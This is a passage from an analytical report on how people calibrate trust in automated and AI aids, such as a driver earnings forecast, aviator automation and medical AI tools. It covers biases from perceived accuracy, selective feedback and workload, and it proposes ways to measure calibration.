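Showing a range raised initial trust, but hedging cancelled the increase. Over the following days, trust and reliance tended to rise more with the range than with the plain weekly display, but neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.06).

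Besides expressing less certainty, the hedge changed the estimate from what "you will earn" to what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average. Drivers may have trusted this version less because it no longer seemed to be about them.

Although drivers with the hedged display started with little trust, nearly all of them kept using the tool. With a dozen drivers in each group, this could be chance. Dropouts also make the trust scores harder to interpret. If disappointed drivers leave, average trust among the rest goes up without anyone changing their mind.

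In the fitted model, drivers who thought the forecast accurate trusted the tool about 0.3 points more on the first day than drivers who did not, but this difference disappeared between the third and fourth days. Trust rose by 0.13 points a day among drivers who did not find the forecast accurate, and hardly at all among those who did. Drivers who earned more than the forecast also counted as finding it inaccurate, which may help explain why trust rose in that group. One driver who always beat the average told the interviewer that he treated the forecast as a low estimate.

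The link between perceived accuracy and reliance depended on how Chen and Sadeh scored reliance. When they scored it as falling, steady or rising, perceived accuracy had no detectable effect of its own. When they combined steady and rising into one category, drivers who thought the forecast accurate were about 21 percentage points more likely to be in it. Trust explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in the three-level measure. But that measure records only changes in reliance, so a driver who followed every recommendation all week would score the same as one who ignored them all.

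The drivers judged the tool's accuracy from memory, so these results measure perceived accuracy and can't show whether the drivers' trust was calibrated. The tool's true accuracy also depended partly on its users. Three of the seven drivers interviewed had adopted its forecasts as earnings goals, and a driver who keeps working until earnings match the forecast makes the tool more accurate.

### Army aviators in a simulator

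In a simulator, researchers can control the accuracy of the aid that professionals use. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They could switch the automation on unprompted or in response to a message that appeared when their performance dropped.

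The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their answers to a trust questionnaire after each trial predicted how long they kept it on. Their use depended more on the task. Over the 68 trials, they switched on automation unprompted for resource management in 59 and for target tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

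Seventeen people are too few to show that trust is unrelated to use. In a simple comparison across 17 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about four times out of five. The repeated trials help measure changes within a person but add little information about differences between people. The result is therefore compatible with either no relationship or the weak one that Patton and Wickens found across laboratory studies. The link may be stronger in medicine. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians' prior attitudes to AI guided whether they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies.

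The similar use at 70 and 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Ranes and colleagues did not ask the aviators how accurate they thought the automation was. The aviators may not have noticed the difference in five minutes, or they may have noticed it and decided, as Ranes and colleagues suggest, that both versions were good enough. Someone doing four tasks at once could reasonably hand one over to either version.

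### What clinicians believe about AI

Many surveys ask clinicians how accurate AI is, but few name a tool whose record could be compared with the answers. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 44 per cent of Australian dermatologists rated the accuracy of AI tools for diagnosing skin cancer as poor or fair and 8 per cent rated it good, while 41 per cent said they lacked the experience to judge. The question covered AI tools in general, which vary in accuracy.

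People's attitudes to an aid also reflect both how accurate they think it is and how much an error would matter. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75 per cent of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would trust AI for stable patients on a ward, but 44 per cent said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. The clinicians may expect AI to make more errors with very sick patients, or they may expect the same number but worry more about each one.

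Even a specific tool's measured accuracy can depend on how researchers score it. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* describes an AI that took a mock version of the British specialist examination. Its accuracy was 68.7 per cent under the strictest marking, but 79.2 per cent when markers left out images the AI could not interpret and counted its doubtful findings as negative. A radiologist who guessed 79 per cent would have been right under the more lenient marking but 10 points too high under the strictest.

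Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, come closer to comparing people's beliefs about an aid with its actual record, though they studied medical students. At a Chinese teaching hospital, 257 students answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. They divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4 per cent of the time, while students working alone on a separate set of similar questions were right 61.7 per cent of the time.

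The researchers did not use a stated estimate of the AI's accuracy. They worked out from each student's change of mind how accurate the student must have taken the advice to be. In a simplified version of this calculation, *a* is the AI's accuracy and wrong advice is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs. The advice should then multiply the odds of the recommended drug by:

4a / (1 − a)

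Suppose a student moves from 40 to 80 points on the drug the AI recommends. The odds have risen sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1, which implies that the student treated the advice as 60 per cent accurate. A student who treated it as 73.4 per cent accurate would have moved to 88 points.

Students who read explanations with the advice treated the AI as 88.2 per cent accurate when it was right and 79.2 per cent accurate when it was wrong. Weighted by how often each happened, the average is about 86 per cent, which is 12 points too high. The 9-point difference shows that the students had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If they had been better at this, the figure for wrong advice would have been well below 73 per cent.

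But the method can't fully separate what students believe about the AI from how they use it. A student who thought the AI was right 73 per cent of the time but simply copied its answer would appear to believe it was almost infallible.

Practising radiologists seem to make the opposite error. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, gained nothing from them. They also overlooked the overlap between the AI's prediction and their own reading, a mistake that would normally make people give the AI too much weight because they count the same evidence twice. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), 227 radiologists were right 90.1 per cent of the time alone and 90.6 per cent with AI. "Calibration" in that analysis refers to radiologists' confidence in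 their own decisions, so it does not show what they thought of the AI.

Expertise could explain why students gave the AI too much weight and radiologists too little, but the experiments also used different kinds of advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* offers some support for the expertise explanation. In that study, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology AI that explained its reasoning. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

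### Selective feedback, changing aids and workload

In most jobs, people learn the truth about only some of an aid's outputs. The parcel program described at the start of this report is right about 90 per cent of the time. An officer who opens only the parcels that set off the alarm, and judges the program by those, would put its accuracy at 49 per cent. Another officer with the same experience might assume that the program was right about every parcel it didn't flag, because no complaints came back, and estimate 91 per cent. The 42-point difference comes entirely from how they treat the unopened parcels.

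The doctors interviewed in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* became more confident in the AI when it agreed with their own reading or with a radiologist's report. The radiologist's report is the better check, provided the radiologist has not used the same AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement) when they read the images with AI assistance, so a second opinion from one of them would partly repeat the AI's.

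Disagreements can also mislead people. In the same study, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. Someone who remembered only these cases would think the AI was right 12 per cent of the time.

An aid's accuracy can also change after people have learned it. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 60 intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling patient alarms, and the share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5 per cent beforehand to 48.9 per cent afterwards. A nurse who still expected four alarms in five to be false would now badly underestimate how often alarms are true. The number of true alarms also nearly doubled, from 141 to 262, so the manual may not have been the only thing that changed. Old attitudes could well outlast such an improvement. Almost all of the 24 nurses surveyed in *Changes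 in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* said that nuisance alarms are frequent and reduce trust.

Workload often rises just as accuracy falls. By the signallers' account, ARS performs worst during disruption, when they are also busiest. They then have more reason to intervene because the system makes poor decisions, but less time to do so. The three sessions with the most disruption were not those with the most interventions, which could mean that these two influences offset each other. Three sessions are too few to show this, and even many more could not separate the influences as long as they occur together. Ranes and colleagues could vary reliability separately from task load because they controlled both.

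Field researchers could still collect the most important missing data. A hospital could ask its doctors how often they think an AI is right, then have specialists judge a random sample of 200 cases without seeing the AI's answers. The sample would have to include cases where nobody had questioned the AI's answer. If the AI is right about 90 per cent of the time, this would estimate its accuracy to within about 4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect an error as large as the one Khanna and colleagues inferred.
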